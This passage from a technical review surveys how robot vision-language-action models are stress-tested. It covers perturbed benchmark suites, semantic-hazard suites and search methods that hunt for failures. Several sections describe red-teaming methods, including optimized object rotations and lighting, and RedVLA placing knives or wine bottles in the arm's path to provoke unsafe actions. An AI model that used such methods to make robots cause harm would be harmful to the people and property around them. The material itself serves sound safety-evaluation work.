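Several teams have built harder suites by modifying LIBERO's tasks. Zhou and colleagues changed the appearance of objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the background. On the Goal tasks, changing the objects' positions reduced the success rates of π0 and OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, to zero, while π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time.

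Some of the most informative tests had no correct movement. In one, the robot was told to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, but the bottle was replaced with a can of soup. The robot picked up the soup. When the bottle was removed instead, the robot reached for the empty spot. When the bottle was back in place but the instruction was changed to "xxx", the robot still put the bottle in the basket. Grasping at air is harmless, but a robot that picks up whatever is in the usual place could pick up a knife instead of a spoon.

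*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger suite, with 10,030 variants of the tasks. It varies seven factors: object layout, camera position, the arm's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. In initial tests of ten models, changes to the camera and the starting pose lowered success rates the most. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera changed and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, fell from 97.1% to 59.7% and 37.2% under the same two changes. New backgrounds lowered its success rate by only 4.7 points.

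Some of these changes are large, although Fei and colleagues call them modest. In some variants the camera is twice as far from the scene, and in others it has moved around the scene by tens of degrees. A robot with a camera bolted to its frame might never encounter such a change. The variants therefore measure how sensitive a policy is to each factor, and their failure rate can't predict how often a robot would fail in a particular home.

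Rewording the instructions did comparatively little harm, apparently because the policy made little use of them. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, its success rate on the Object tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, the success rate dropped nearly to zero, and the robot often carried out the original task instead. Most LIBERO scenes have only one or a few tasks, so a policy can often guess the task from the images.

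When two changes were combined, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded less often than multiplying their separate effects would predict. A suite that changes one factor at a time will therefore underestimate how often a policy fails when, for instance, the light is dim and the camera has moved.

### Recent scores

Newer models do much better on LIBERO-Plus. The table shows success rates from late 2026. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports the result for the world-action model of that name, and *RoboSeed* (2026) reports the result for ABot-M0. Grachev and colleagues obtained the other results using a fixed sample of 420 variants.

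| Policy | Standard LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| ΔWAM | 98.2% | 87.8% |
| π0.5 | 97.7% | 85.5% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.5% | 82.6% |
| Replay of demonstrations | 91.7% | 82.4% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.9% | 80.2% |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8% | 80.0% |
| VLA-JEPA | 97.2% | 74.0% |
| X-VLA | 94.5% | 64.5% |
| SmolVLA | 82.2% | 27.9% |

In 2025, the best model without special training scored 69.6% on LIBERO-Plus. Scores have improved most for changes to the arm's starting pose, from a best of 46.2% in 2025 to 96.2% with ΔWAM. The claim that VLAs collapse under small changes therefore no longer holds for the best models, though ΔWAM still has trouble with new camera angles and large rearrangements of objects.

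The replay program did better on the LIBERO-Plus variants than seven of the nine VLAs that Grachev and colleagues tested. The variants keep the original tasks, so the original demonstrations remain useful. A high score therefore shows that a policy tolerates these changes, but not that it understands the task.

Stray text in the benchmark's instructions also affects some of the scores. Ide and colleagues found that 84.7% of the variants have instructions ending in text such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". When they removed it, a version of SmolVLA trained on LIBERO-Plus data improved from 7.3% to 59.0% on the Object variants. The eight models outside the SmolVLA family changed by at most 8.2 points. SmolVLA's low score in the table is probably largely due to this text.

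*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) adds visual problems that can arise during a run, such as delayed images and conflicting camera views. It tested six models, using about 196,000 simulated episodes and 200 runs on a real arm. The models often succeeded when most of an object was hidden, but did much worse when the point of contact was hidden or objects were not in their usual places.

### Adding one difficulty after another

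In *LIBERO-X*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine changes instead of testing them separately. Their suite has five levels, and each level keeps the changes from the levels below it. They fine-tuned five models on new demonstrations and ran each task ten times.

| Level | Change added | π0.5 | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small shifts in position | 65.2% | 39.4% |
| 2 | Larger shifts | 53.2% | 29.6% |
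| 3 | Objects swap places, extra objects appear | 36.0% | 17.0% |
| 4 | New colours, textures, sizes and unfamiliar objects | 24.1% | 11.5% |
| 5 | Reworded instructions | 18.0% | 8.2% |

The largest average drop came at level 3, when objects swapped places. At level 4, π0.5 succeeded in 28.9% of tasks with confusingly similar objects but only 7.2% of tasks with unfamiliar ones. Nearly all the models failed almost every task with three or more steps.

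Two features of the design help explain why the scores are low even at level 1. The training set has 2,520 demonstrations for 600 tasks, or about four per task, compared with 50 per task in LIBERO. The time limit is 1.1 times the average human time, and success rates kept rising until the limit reached about 1.3 times, so some of the failures were just slow runs.

Wang and colleagues also tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on the 20,000 demonstrations from LIBERO-Plus. It scored 0.9% at level 1, compared with 29.0% for the version trained on their own data. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of movements in their demonstrations. But their version was also trained on the scenes they built the tests from, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from variety.

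### VLATest and generated scenes

All these suites are still fixed lists of tests. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *VLATest*, instead wrote a program that generates new scenes automatically. It can vary ten settings:

- the type, position and orientation of the target objects
- the number, type, position and orientation of the other objects
- the brightness of the light
- the position and orientation of the camera

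The program first randomly selects the target objects and checks them against a handwritten list of impossible combinations, such as an apple balanced on a ball. It then places them at random, at least 15 cm apart, and adds other objects. The tester can also have it change the light or the camera.

The researchers generated 18,604 scenes for four tasks and tested seven models in 78,604 simulations, which took more than 580 hours of GPU time. The models, released between 2022 and 2024, rarely succeeded. On average, they picked up the right object in 12.8% of scenes, moved one object near another in 6.0%, put one on top of another in 1.2% and put one inside another in 0.5%. The highest success rate on any task was 34.4%, for a version of Google's RT-1 picking up objects.

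Adding four unrelated objects cut the average success rate for picking up an object from 17.3% to 8.3%. With objects absent from the training data, it fell from 12.8% to 3.3%. The team also repeated 1,434 successful runs with changed lighting or a changed camera position. After random changes in brightness, 61.3% still succeeded, and after the camera moved by up to 5 cm and turned by up to 5 degrees, 34.0% still succeeded. The drops in these repeated runs may be somewhat too large because, if a policy's movements are partly random, some of the original successes were lucky and would not have recurred even in an unchanged scene.

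The team also measured how many places on the desk the target objects had occupied. Ten scenes covered about 9% of the places, 100 covered about 64%, and 1,000 covered all of them. Random draws over a grid of 100 squares would give nearly the same figures, so full coverage here means only that a target had been in each part of the desk. The measure does not include combinations of target position with light, camera and other objects.

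VLATest calls its tool a fuzzer, but the tool doesn't learn from earlier runs, so it is a form of random testing. The paper suggests using search-based methods to choose object positions more efficiently. For the models it tested, search would have added little, because if a policy already fails 87% of random scenes, even a perfect search can find at most 1.15 times as many failures per run. On LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 fails 14.5% of the variants, so a perfect search of such a space could find about seven times as many failures per run as random sampling.

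### Suites for semantic hazards

LIBERO, its variants and VLATest all count task failures. Other curated suites cover semantic hazards, which arise from what objects are and what people use them for. For example, a robot might be told to store bleach in an empty juice bottle. If its gripper stays a metre away from everyone and never presses hard, every distance and force score will be well above zero, but someone could drink the bleach hours later. A person reading the instruction would recognise this danger immediately.

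*SafeAgentBench* (2024) tests this kind of judgement in planners built on language models. In a simulated home, the planner receives hazardous tasks, some with an obvious danger and some with a hidden one. Longer tasks can include a single risky step. The benchmark measures both how well the planner plans and whether it refuses hazardous tasks. Even the best planners often failed to refuse them. Ones with better language models made better plans but were hardly more aware of danger, so a planner's success rate is a poor guide to its safety. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, so these results can't show how often a current one would refuse.

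*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a larger suite with 1,350 hazardous tasks and 9,900 instructions, covering risks to people, the surroundings and the robot. The suite grades perception, planning and execution separately. Many of the systems tested could recognize a hazard but didn't account for it when planning or acting. A single pass-or-fail grade would not have shown where they failed, and a developer who saw only that grade might have tried to improve the robot's vision.

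ASIMOV, a benchmark from *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), tests whether models understand physical safety in situations a robot might face. It is also used to compare "constitutions", written sets of rules that a model should follow. Automatically revising one machine-written constitution raised its alignment rate from 68.7% to 80.6%, so about one judgement in five was still wrong by the benchmark's standard.

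These suites mostly test decisions, but a good decision can still lead to a dangerous movement. A planner may correctly refuse to bottle the bleach, but on a harmless task the VLA it directs may still swing a knife past someone's hand. Refusal tests make sense only for a system that can refuse. The policies that Zhou and colleagues tested acted even when the instruction was "xxx", so a robot that uses such a policy needs a separate component to reject dangerous instructions.

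### The costs of a fixed suite

Curated suites take a lot of human work. LIBERO has 6,500 demonstrations, and people recorded another 2,520 for LIBERO-X with a virtual-reality headset. Generating scenes automatically saves some of this work, but VLATest still needed its list of impossible combinations, and two researchers checked every reworded instruction by hand. Falsification also takes manual work, since someone has to write the requirement and define the search space.

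A published suite also becomes less informative as developers train for it. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on demonstrations that included the same kinds of changes as their tests. Its success rate under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, while under changes to the arm's starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Such training may make a robot more reliable, but afterwards the camera score no longer shows how the policy handles a kind of change it has never seen.

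A fixed suite also can't adapt to the policy under test. Fei and colleagues sorted their variants into difficulty levels using the results of four models, and different variants may be hard for a later model. *RoboSeed* ran each variant only once, which is enough for an average over 10,030 variants but not to distinguish a scene where the policy always fails from one where it failed by chance.

The most useful tests for X-VLA would move objects just far enough to turn success into failure. π0.5 handles most of those shifts, so its most useful tests would probably be different. Researchers have begun to search LIBERO's scenes for each model's weak points.

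## Experiments that set search against random scenes

In a fair test of guided search, the search and a random baseline use the same policy, search space and number of rollouts, and are compared by how many failures each finds. Several teams have compared the two on vision-language-action models (VLAs) since 2025, though not always with equal budgets. Li and colleagues scored GR00T's runs with signal temporal logic (STL), but three of the other teams gave their search only a pass or fail for each rollout.

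### A search that learns from passes and failures

In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) tested VLAs on one task, picking up an object, in the simulator SimplerEnv. Each scene had one of seven objects, such as a can, a carrot or a spoon, placed at some angle and position within an area of about 45 by 40 cm. They chose this task because it is simple and VLAs had done best on it in earlier studies, so failures should be harder to find than on other tasks.

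For each test, their program draws a batch of random candidate scenes. At first it runs the candidate that differs most from all the scenes it has already run. Once it has seen at least one success and one failure, it trains a surrogate model to predict failure from the object, its position and its angle. It retrains the surrogate after every test. One version of the search sorts the candidates by their distance from earlier tests and runs the first one that the surrogate expects to fail. Another version gives each candidate a score:

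α × predicted chance of failure + (1 − α) × distance from earlier tests

The program scales the distance to between 0 and 1, and the weight α grows with each test until it reaches 0.85 at test 170 of 200. The search therefore explores widely at first and later concentrates on likely failures. Suppose candidate A has a predicted chance of failure of 0.8 and a distance of 0.2, while candidate B has 0.4 and 0.9. At test 50, α is 0.25, so A scores 0.35 and B scores 0.78, and the program runs B. At test 170, A scores 0.71 and B scores 0.48, so it runs A.

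Kanwal and colleagues compared four versions of this search with random testing and with a method that seeks only diversity. They ran each method ten times on each of four VLAs, with 200 scenes per run. The table gives the median share of scenes that failed, using the best version of the search for each policy. The last column gives the largest gain any search could achieve, 1/p.

| Policy | Random | Diversity only | Guided search | Gain over random | Largest possible gain |
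|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% | 1.02 times | 1.05 times |

On GR00T, about 71 of 200 random scenes led to failures, compared with about 131 of 200 guided scenes. OpenVLA failed in almost every scene, so the search could add almost no failures. Picking the best of four search versions after seeing the results makes the search look slightly better than it is, but even the weakest version had a failure rate of 62.8% on GR00T and 52.7% on EO-1.

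Diversity alone added at most 1.5 percentage points. Evenly spread tests fall in each region roughly in proportion to its size, as uniform random draws do on average. The surrogate therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain.

The extra failures were mostly in places where random testing had also found some. The number of failures on GR00T rose by 83%, but the share of position bins with at least one failure rose only from 78.2% to 83.0%. The version with the most failures on GR00T found failures with 84.8% of the seven objects on average, compared with 95.7% for random testing. The version that scores candidates with the formula above had a failure share 2.5 points lower than that version's but found failures with 97.1% of the objects, so it is probably a better choice for an engineer who wants to know everything that is wrong.

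### Why a larger share of failures does not mean a worse robot

The statement in Kanwal and colleagues' abstract that GR00T's "success rate dropped from 64.4% to 34.7%" is misleading, because the policy stayed the same and only the choice of scenes changed. GR00T would still succeed in about 64% of scenes drawn evenly from the search space.

Suppose a robot fails whenever a spoon lies near the left edge of the table and succeeds in all other scenes, and that scenes with a spoon there make up 5% of the search space. The robot will fail in 5% of random tests. If a search learns the pattern and places a spoon there in half of its tests, the robot will fail in 50% of them. The robot is equally reliable in both cases, and someone using it would still see it fail in 5% of scenes if those scenes were distributed as in the search space.

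The guided share is still useful for comparing two search methods on one policy.

### Searching for the worst version of a scene

*Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) used CMA-ES to search for the changes to LIBERO scenes that would most disrupt the policy. It ran a separate search for each of three kinds of change: rotating an object, adding a light, and moving an everyday image, such as a barcode, across the tabletop. The rotation has three parameters, the light has four and the image has two.

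To score a run, the program takes the cosine of the angle between each movement command and the command at the same step of a normal run. The cosine is 1 if the two commands point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The program adds up the cosines, reverses the sign of the total and adds a large bonus if the robot fails the task. Without the bonus, a 200-step run identical to the normal one scores −200, and a run whose commands are all perpendicular to the normal ones scores 0.

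This is a graded score, but it measures how unusual a run is, whereas an STL margin measures how close the run came to breaking a requirement. A robot that reaches around the other side of a bowl may differ from the normal run at every step and still succeed, which is why Liu and colleagues added the bonus. The comparison also becomes less meaningful once the two runs diverge, because the robot then responds to different images.

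The table shows average failure rates across LIBERO's four groups of tasks. In each pair, the first figure is for random settings and the second is for optimized ones.

| Policy | Unchanged scenes | Rotated object | Added light | Image on table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 56% / 83% | 38% / 63% | 33% / 71% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 42% / 68% | 26% / 48% | 21% / 56% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 49.5% / 88% | 12.5% / 34.5% | 14.3% / 63.8% |
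| π0.5 | 4% | 35% / 86% | 5% / 12% | 12% / 46% |

π0.5 was the most reliable of these models in unchanged scenes. Random lighting hardly affected it, and optimized lighting caused failures in only 12% of runs. Optimized rotations, however, made it fail about as often as the much weaker OpenVLA. Small differences in the table may be due to chance. On the Spatial tasks, for example, UniVLA failed in 11% of unchanged scenes but only 5% of scenes with a random added light.

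The random and optimized tests did not have equal budgets. Each search tried 10 settings in each of 50 rounds, or 500 in total, and the optimized figure describes the settings it arrived at. The random figure describes settings drawn before any optimization. The table therefore shows how much worse scenes become after a search, but not how many more failures the search finds per rollout. Measuring that would require testing 500 random settings as well.

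For π0.5 on the Spatial tasks with rotated objects, the failure rate was 18% at the start of the search, 93% after 40 rounds and 98% at the end. If the rate rose steadily between these points, a rough estimate is that the search found 320 failures in 500 settings, about 3.5 times the 90 or so expected from 500 random settings.

Many of those failures would be close variants of each other. Liu and colleagues tested this by widening the distribution of settings the search had converged on. When they made it ten times as wide, π0.5's failure rate on the same tasks fell from 98% to 18%, the same as for random rotations. The dangerous orientations therefore occupy a small part of the space. Search is most useful in such cases, but a tester looking for a different weakness would have to search again.

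Some of the rotations may also be unfair tests. The search could turn an object to any angle, to simulate accidents such as a knocked-over cup, and some objects may be impossible for any policy to grasp at certain angles. But at least some of the failures were avoidable, because π0.5's worst-case failure rate for rotations fell from 85.8% to 56.8% after Liu and colleagues trained it on scenes that the search had found.

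### Searching for many kinds of failure

Quality diversity search sorts scenes into categories and keeps the worst failure in each, to avoid finding the same failure repeatedly. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied it to VLAs with a method called Q-DEG.

The search space has 25 settings, which control the positions of the objects, the position and angle of the camera, the position of the light, and the colours of the table background and of reflections. Random values could make an instruction meaningless, for example by moving a bowl far away from the plate it is supposed to be next to. A separate program therefore repairs each invalid scene with the smallest change that makes the task meaningful again.

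Q-DEG categorises scenes by the activity of the policy's network just before it chooses its first movement. It compresses this activity into two numbers, which place the scene in one cell of a 100 by 100 grid, so scenes that produce similar activity fall into the same cell. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a developer renting a hosted VLA would not have.

CMA-ES proposes the scenes, and Q-DEG rewards it for failures in cells where it has found few before. Each cell has a threshold that starts at zero, and the reward is the scene's failure rate minus the threshold. Suppose the policy fails three of its four runs in the first scene in a cell. The reward is 0.75, and the threshold then rises a tenth of the way to the failure rate, to 0.075. For the next scene in that cell with the same failure rate, the reward is 0.675, and by the eleventh it is 0.26. By then CMA-ES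 can get a higher reward by moving to another cell. If it stops making progress, it restarts from one of the stored scenes.

### Why four rollouts make a noisy score

Q-DEG runs the policy four times in each scene and scores the scene by the share of runs that fail. Only five results are possible, so many scenes tie. Zhao and colleagues also set the score to zero if all four runs fail, because they wanted scenes that the robot can sometimes handle. They later trained the policy on its own successful runs in those scenes.

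Chance has a large effect on such a score. If a policy fails half the time in a scene, the standard error of the rate measured over four runs is 25 percentage points. Suppose one scene has a true failure rate of 60% and another 40%. With Q-DEG's scoring, four runs in each will rank them correctly 49% of the time, tie them 25% and reverse them 26%. The rising thresholds break some of the ties, but they can't remove the error.

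Scoring a scene zero when every run fails is also a problem for safety testing. A policy that fails 90% of the time in a scene has a 66% chance of failing all four runs there. The search then treats one of the most serious weaknesses like a perfectly safe scene.

### How the advantage depends on the policy

Zhao and colleagues gave each method 3,200 rollouts, enough for 800 scenes, and repeated the comparison three times. One baseline made small random changes to the standard LIBERO scenes. The other used CMA-ES to maximize failures, with no reward for diversity. The team counted the scenes where the policy failed at least once but not every time.

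All three methods found hundreds of these scenes. On π0-FAST and OpenVLA-OFT, plain CMA-ES found about as many as Q-DEG, but its scenes resembled each other more. Q-DEG found more than either baseline only on π0.5, the hardest model to make fail. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to Q-DEG's diverse scenes, each of which can be a starting point for reaching unusual failures.

They then ran the original policies four times on a sample of the scenes each method had found. The table shows how often the policies failed.

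| Scenes | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO tasks | 3.2% | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| Found by random changes | 70.9% | 43.8% | 22.6% |
| Found by plain CMA-ES | 72.1% | 54.3% | 45.0% |
| Found by Q-DEG | 45.2% | 52.8% | 62.0% |

Random changes produced harder scenes than Q-DEG did for the weakest policy, but for the strongest policy, Q-DEG's scenes caused failures 2.7 times as often as the randomly changed ones. These results fit the theory that guidance is most useful when random failures are rare. The rates cover only scenes that each method had already selected, so they don't show how many rollouts it took to find them.

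The size of the search space matters as much as the strength of the policy. Zhao and colleagues also tried drawing all 25 settings uniformly from their full ranges. Most of these scenes were so unusual that the policies failed every time, which left few that met the condition of at least one success and one failure. Out of 800 scenes, an average of 0 met it for π0-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5. If the measure had been the number of failed rollouts, this method might well have beaten every search on π0-FAST. A tester can make either random testing or guided search look better by choosing how far the scenes may depart from normal.

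### Choosing tests before running them

A tester can also pick promising scenes without waiting for results. *VLAMotor* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used VLATest's random generator to produce a pool of candidate scenes. It passes each candidate through the VLA and compares the network's internal activity with its activity on the training data. It prioritises candidates that are far from every training example, or where the VLA's planned movement disagrees with the movements in the nearest examples. It then removes candidates that are too similar to each other.

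VLAMotor doesn't learn from the rollouts, so it is not a falsifier in the usual sense. It can rank a scene without running it to the end, but it needs the policy's training data, which many developers don't publish.

Liao and colleagues compared VLAMotor with plain VLATest on four tasks, using OpenVLA and a version of RT-1. Each method had 800 tests. VLATest's random scenes led to 669 failures and VLAMotor's scenes to 723, an increase of 8%. The increase is too large to be explained by chance if the tests were independent, but it means VLAMotor needs only slightly fewer rollouts to find the same number of failures. The increase could not have exceeded 20%, because the policies already failed in 84% of the random scenes. VLAMotor had a larger effect on the variety of tests. Coverage of object positions, by VLAMotor's own measure, rose from 63.75% to 82.68%.

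VLAMotor's tests also made π0.5 fail 385 times out of 400. The same policy passes 85.5% of LIBERO-Plus, but that benchmark uses different tasks and simulated robots. The experiment has no random baseline for π0.5 because VLATest did not support the model, so the 96% failure rate could come from good test selection, or π0.5 might have failed nearly all random scenes in this setting too.

### Training an agent to predict failures

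*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to look for a policy's weaknesses. In the simpler version, the agent changes a scene step by step, for example by making the table black and then dimming the light, until the policy fails. The agent is rewarded when the policy fails and penalised when it succeeds, so it also learns from pass or fail alone.

Sagar and colleagues' more ambitious version needs fewer rollouts during the search. They first collect labelled successes and failures and train a network to place scenes with similar outcomes near each other. The agent then moves through this map, and its reward is based on the outcome of the nearest labelled scene. It loses some reward if it moves far from the labelled scenes or keeps choosing the same one. After training, the agent can estimate how likely a new scene is to cause a failure.

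Sagar and colleagues tested these estimates on 500 pairs of one success and one failure, checking whether the agent rated the failure as more likely to fail. Guessing would be right half the time. The best agent was right 80.7% of the time on average, while another reinforcement learning algorithm reached 75.0% and a third only 52.2%. GPT-4o, which is now an old model, reached 54.3% after seeing five examples. They also report finding up to 23% more distinct weaknesses than vision-language models did. These comparisons show that the agent predicts failures better than the alternatives, but they don't show whether it finds more failures per rollout than random testing, which was not among the baselines.

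Most of the policies in these experiments were small and trained for a single task. In another test with known scene changes, the agent found one or two types of failure in each of three VLAs (SmolVLA, π0 and GR00T) and three to six in the smaller policies.

For a short list of known changes, the agent is probably not worth training. The main list had 21 changes to the colour of the cube, table and robot, the size of the cube and table, and the lighting. Training the agent took about 12 hours on an NVIDIA H100, a powerful data-centre processor. Wang and colleagues' VLATest simulations averaged about 27 seconds each, and at that speed a tester could run each of the 21 changes 20 times in just over three hours. The learned map makes more sense when there are too many changes to try one by one. On 21 changes the agent had not seen in training, its accuracy was between 61% and 80%, depending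 on the task and policy.

### When an even spread of tests works better

A search that concentrates on failures too early can misrepresent where they occur. An, He and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models*, placed one irrelevant object on the table and varied only its position. The policies failed in 15% to 58% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. The failures clustered in areas that differed between policies.

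An and colleagues divided the table into 49 squares and compared three ways of using 980 rollouts to find the most dangerous squares. The first drew positions at random. The second, a simple adaptive search, ran five rollouts in every square and then used the other 735 on the ten squares that looked worst. The third ran 20 rollouts in every square. Each method produced a list of seven squares, which the team checked against a map made with about ten times as many rollouts.

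An and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged squares that are dangerous with the share of dangerous squares that the method flags, and has a maximum of 1. Across five VLAs, the average was 0.410 for random positions, 0.500 for the adaptive search and 0.678 for the even spread. They suggest that the adaptive search may have relied too early on unreliable estimates. For instance, a square with a true failure rate of 60% has a 9% chance of showing at most one failure in its first five tests, and the search may then never test it again.

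The gap between random positions and the even spread is surprising. Random positions would also have put about 20 tests in each square, usually give or take four or five, so the two methods had similar information. Part of the difference may be due to chance. The result also concerns how well each method maps failures, not how many it finds. The adaptive search spent three quarters of its budget in the squares that looked worst, so it may well have seen the most failed runs. A developer who wants a few examples to fix could prefer it, but one who has to decide where the robot may safely work needs the map.

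### How much the searches save

The experiments differ in what the search learns from and in how fair the comparison is.

| Study | Information used to choose tests | Compared with | Equal budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanwal and colleagues | Pass or fail | Random and diversity-only testing | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Graded difference from a normal run, plus a bonus for failure | Random settings | No |
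| Zhao and colleagues | Share of four runs that failed | Random changes and plain CMA-ES | Yes |
| Liao and colleagues | Distance from training data, before any rollout | VLATest | Yes |
| Sagar and colleagues | Pass or fail | Other learning algorithms and language models | No random baseline |
| An and colleagues | None (20 tests in every square) | Random and adaptive testing | Yes |

FATE-VLA and VLAMotor give the clearest figures on failures per rollout, with guided search finding 2% to 83% more than random scenes. To collect 100 failures of GR00T, a tester would need about 281 random scenes or 153 guided ones. At 27 seconds per simulation, guided search saves about an hour. It would save more time on physical robots or with slower models, but random testing is a practical choice when the model fails in a third of random scenes.

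Search should help most when failures are rare, but none of these experiments tests a policy that fails in, for example, one scene in a thousand. Evidence from a related problem suggests that search can help there. *Where World Models Break (2026)* looked for errors in world models, which predict how a scene will change. Each attempt used 64 tests chosen from 12,016 candidates. Random testing reached a set error score in 10.9% of attempts, a standard Bayesian method in 40.6%, and a new method called BASINLENS in 54.7%. The random result implies that only about 0.2% of the candidates reached that score. However, the search had a graded score to guide it, and it is uncertain whether robot policies would produce one as informative.

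A search that uses only pass-or-fail results would have more difficulty. FATE-VLA can't train its surrogate until it has found a failure. If one scene in a thousand fails, 200 random scenes have an 82% chance of containing no failures. The search would then use its whole budget looking for diverse scenes, which hardly improved on random testing in Kanwal and colleagues' experiments. A graded score, such as the distance between the gripper and the object when the gripper closed, could guide the search from the first test.

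### How many different failures they find

To measure variety, Kanwal and colleagues and Liao and colleagues counted the object positions their tests covered, while Zhao and colleagues used an image model to measure how different the scenes looked. None of these measures counts the underlying causes of failure. A single cause, such as a gripper that closes too early, can produce failures at opposite ends of a table, and failures in nearly identical scenes can have different causes.

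Training a policy on one set of failures and testing it on another gives some indirect evidence of the first set's diversity, because fixing many different weaknesses should also help with failures that other methods found. Zhao and colleagues trained each policy on its own successful runs in the scenes from each method, then averaged its success on the standard tasks and on all three sets of held-out scenes. Diversity clearly helped OpenVLA-OFT, whose average rose from 61.4% to 79.2% with Q-DEG's scenes but only to 64.8% with those from plain CMA-ES. It made little difference to π0.5, which averaged 80.9% with Q-DEG's scenes and 79.1% with those from CMA-ES.

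### What the computation costs

FATE-VLA adds little computation to the rollouts, because its surrogates are small decision trees and random forests, which average the predictions of many trees. VLAMotor needs only a brief calculation for each candidate, plus a record of the policy's activity on its training data. Most of Q-DEG's rollouts repeat scenes that have already been run. Its 3,200 rollouts cover only 800 scenes and would take about 24 hours at 27 seconds each.

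Repeating a scene tests whether a failure happens again, which a count of failures per rollout doesn't measure. Kanwal and colleagues ran each scene once, so some of their failures might not happen again. A tester could run every scene once and repeat only those that fail. In a search like the one on GR00T, three extra runs for each of the 131 failures would add 393 rollouts, far fewer than running every scene four times would require.

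### The missing comparison with curated benchmarks

None of these teams compared a search with a curated benchmark at an equal budget. Liao and colleagues argue that a numerical comparison would not be meaningful because a benchmark has a fixed set of inputs. This is a reasonable objection to comparing coverage, which a benchmark's designers decide in advance, but a tester can still count the failures each method finds in the same number of rollouts.

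The closest available figures come from Zhao and colleagues' experiment, in which π0.5 failed 1.6% of the standard LIBERO runs (about eight in 500) and 62% of the runs in Q-DEG's scenes. However, Q-DEG had already used thousands of rollouts to find those scenes, and the standard tasks contain none of the changes it was allowed to make. π0.5's failure rate was 22.6% even in scenes with random changes.

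A fairer experiment would let the search choose from the benchmark's own scenes. LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 variants, and π0.5 fails about 14.5% of them, so a random sample of 500 would contain about 73 failures. A search that also ran 500 variants could try a few of each type, learn which types π0.5 fails most often, and choose the rest accordingly. If it found 200 failures, the gain would be due to the choice of tests, since both methods used the same list.

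Such an experiment would still count only task failures, as all six studies did. A run with a dangerous side effect counts as a success if the robot completes the task, so a search that learns from these results will avoid similar scenes.

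## Searching for physical harm instead of task failure

An optimizer rewarded for task failures finds whichever failures are easiest to cause. For a robot that picks up fruit, these are mostly dropped apples and failed grasps, which injure nobody. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 earlier methods for attacking vision-language-action models (VLAs) or probing them for weaknesses, and classes only three as aiming at unsafe behaviour. One of the three, Eva-VLA, rewarded its optimizer for unusual movements and failed tasks.

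A search for task failures also misses runs in which the robot completes its task dangerously. Zhang and colleagues put hazards such as knives and wine bottles into LIBERO scenes and tested six VLAs. In 63.6% of π0.5's runs, the robot completed the task but broke a safety rule.

### What a harm score needs

To search for harm, the tester needs a physical quantity that the simulator can record, such as contact force, speed or the distance between a blade and a hand. The tester also needs a threshold at which that quantity becomes harmful. RedVLA's default threshold for contact force is 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10 kg object.

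Force alone is a poor guide for a search because it is zero until there is contact. Whether the gripper misses a bottle by 2 cm or by 50 cm, the force on the bottle is 0 N and the margin is 100. A tester can avoid this plateau by scoring runs without contact on their closest distance and runs with contact on their peak force.

The threshold should also match the harm. RedVLA's 100 N threshold is an adjustable setting for detecting events such as a smashed plate, and nothing suggests that it is a safe limit for a human hand. RedVLA's four hazard categories are damage to household goods, misuse of dangerous items, damage to the robot and harm to the surroundings, such as a fire. None directly measures injury to a person, so carrying a knife may count as a "violation" even if the robot cuts no one.

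Finally, the robot must still be able to do the task safely. Otherwise an optimizer could cover the table with wine glasses and report that the robot breaks them. Zhang and colleagues write the aim as a constrained problem:

maximize the expected harm, subject to expected task reward ≥ δ

Here δ is the lowest reward that counts as completing the task. The constraint excludes scenes where the hazard makes the task impossible, but a policy can meet it and still cause harm every time. Showing that the harm was avoidable requires a separate check that the task can be done safely.

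### Three ways for harm to occur

RedVLA's rules cover harm that is instant, cumulative or conditional. A single event counts as an instant violation, such as the gripper closing on a knife or the arm hitting a wine bottle. For cumulative harm, RedVLA counts repeated events. One knock against a bowl may do no damage, so it reports a violation only when the number of knocks exceeds a limit.

Conditional harm depends on an earlier event. Putting a book on a stove is harmless if the stove is cold, but can start a fire if the robot has already turned it on. Another rule of this type covers a fork in a microwave with the door closed. Curated safety suites contain similar hazards, but many of them test only whether a model recognizes or refuses the dangerous action, while here the robot has to carry it out.

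Each rule gives only a pass or a fail, so RedVLA guides its search by the path of the robot's own arm.

### How RedVLA moves a hazard into the arm's path

The method starts with a normal run of the task. A program marks the places where the gripper closes, where it travels more than 5 cm in a second, and where it repeatedly bobs up and down. A hazard in one of these places is more likely to affect the robot than one in a corner of the table.

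An annotator then chooses a safety rule and a matching hazard, places the hazard in a marked area and runs a trial policy. If the policy behaves safely, the annotator adjusts the hazard by hand until the policy behaves unsafely. The annotator and a reviewer also check that the task can still be done without a collision. Each scene takes three to five minutes to build, and the team made 135.

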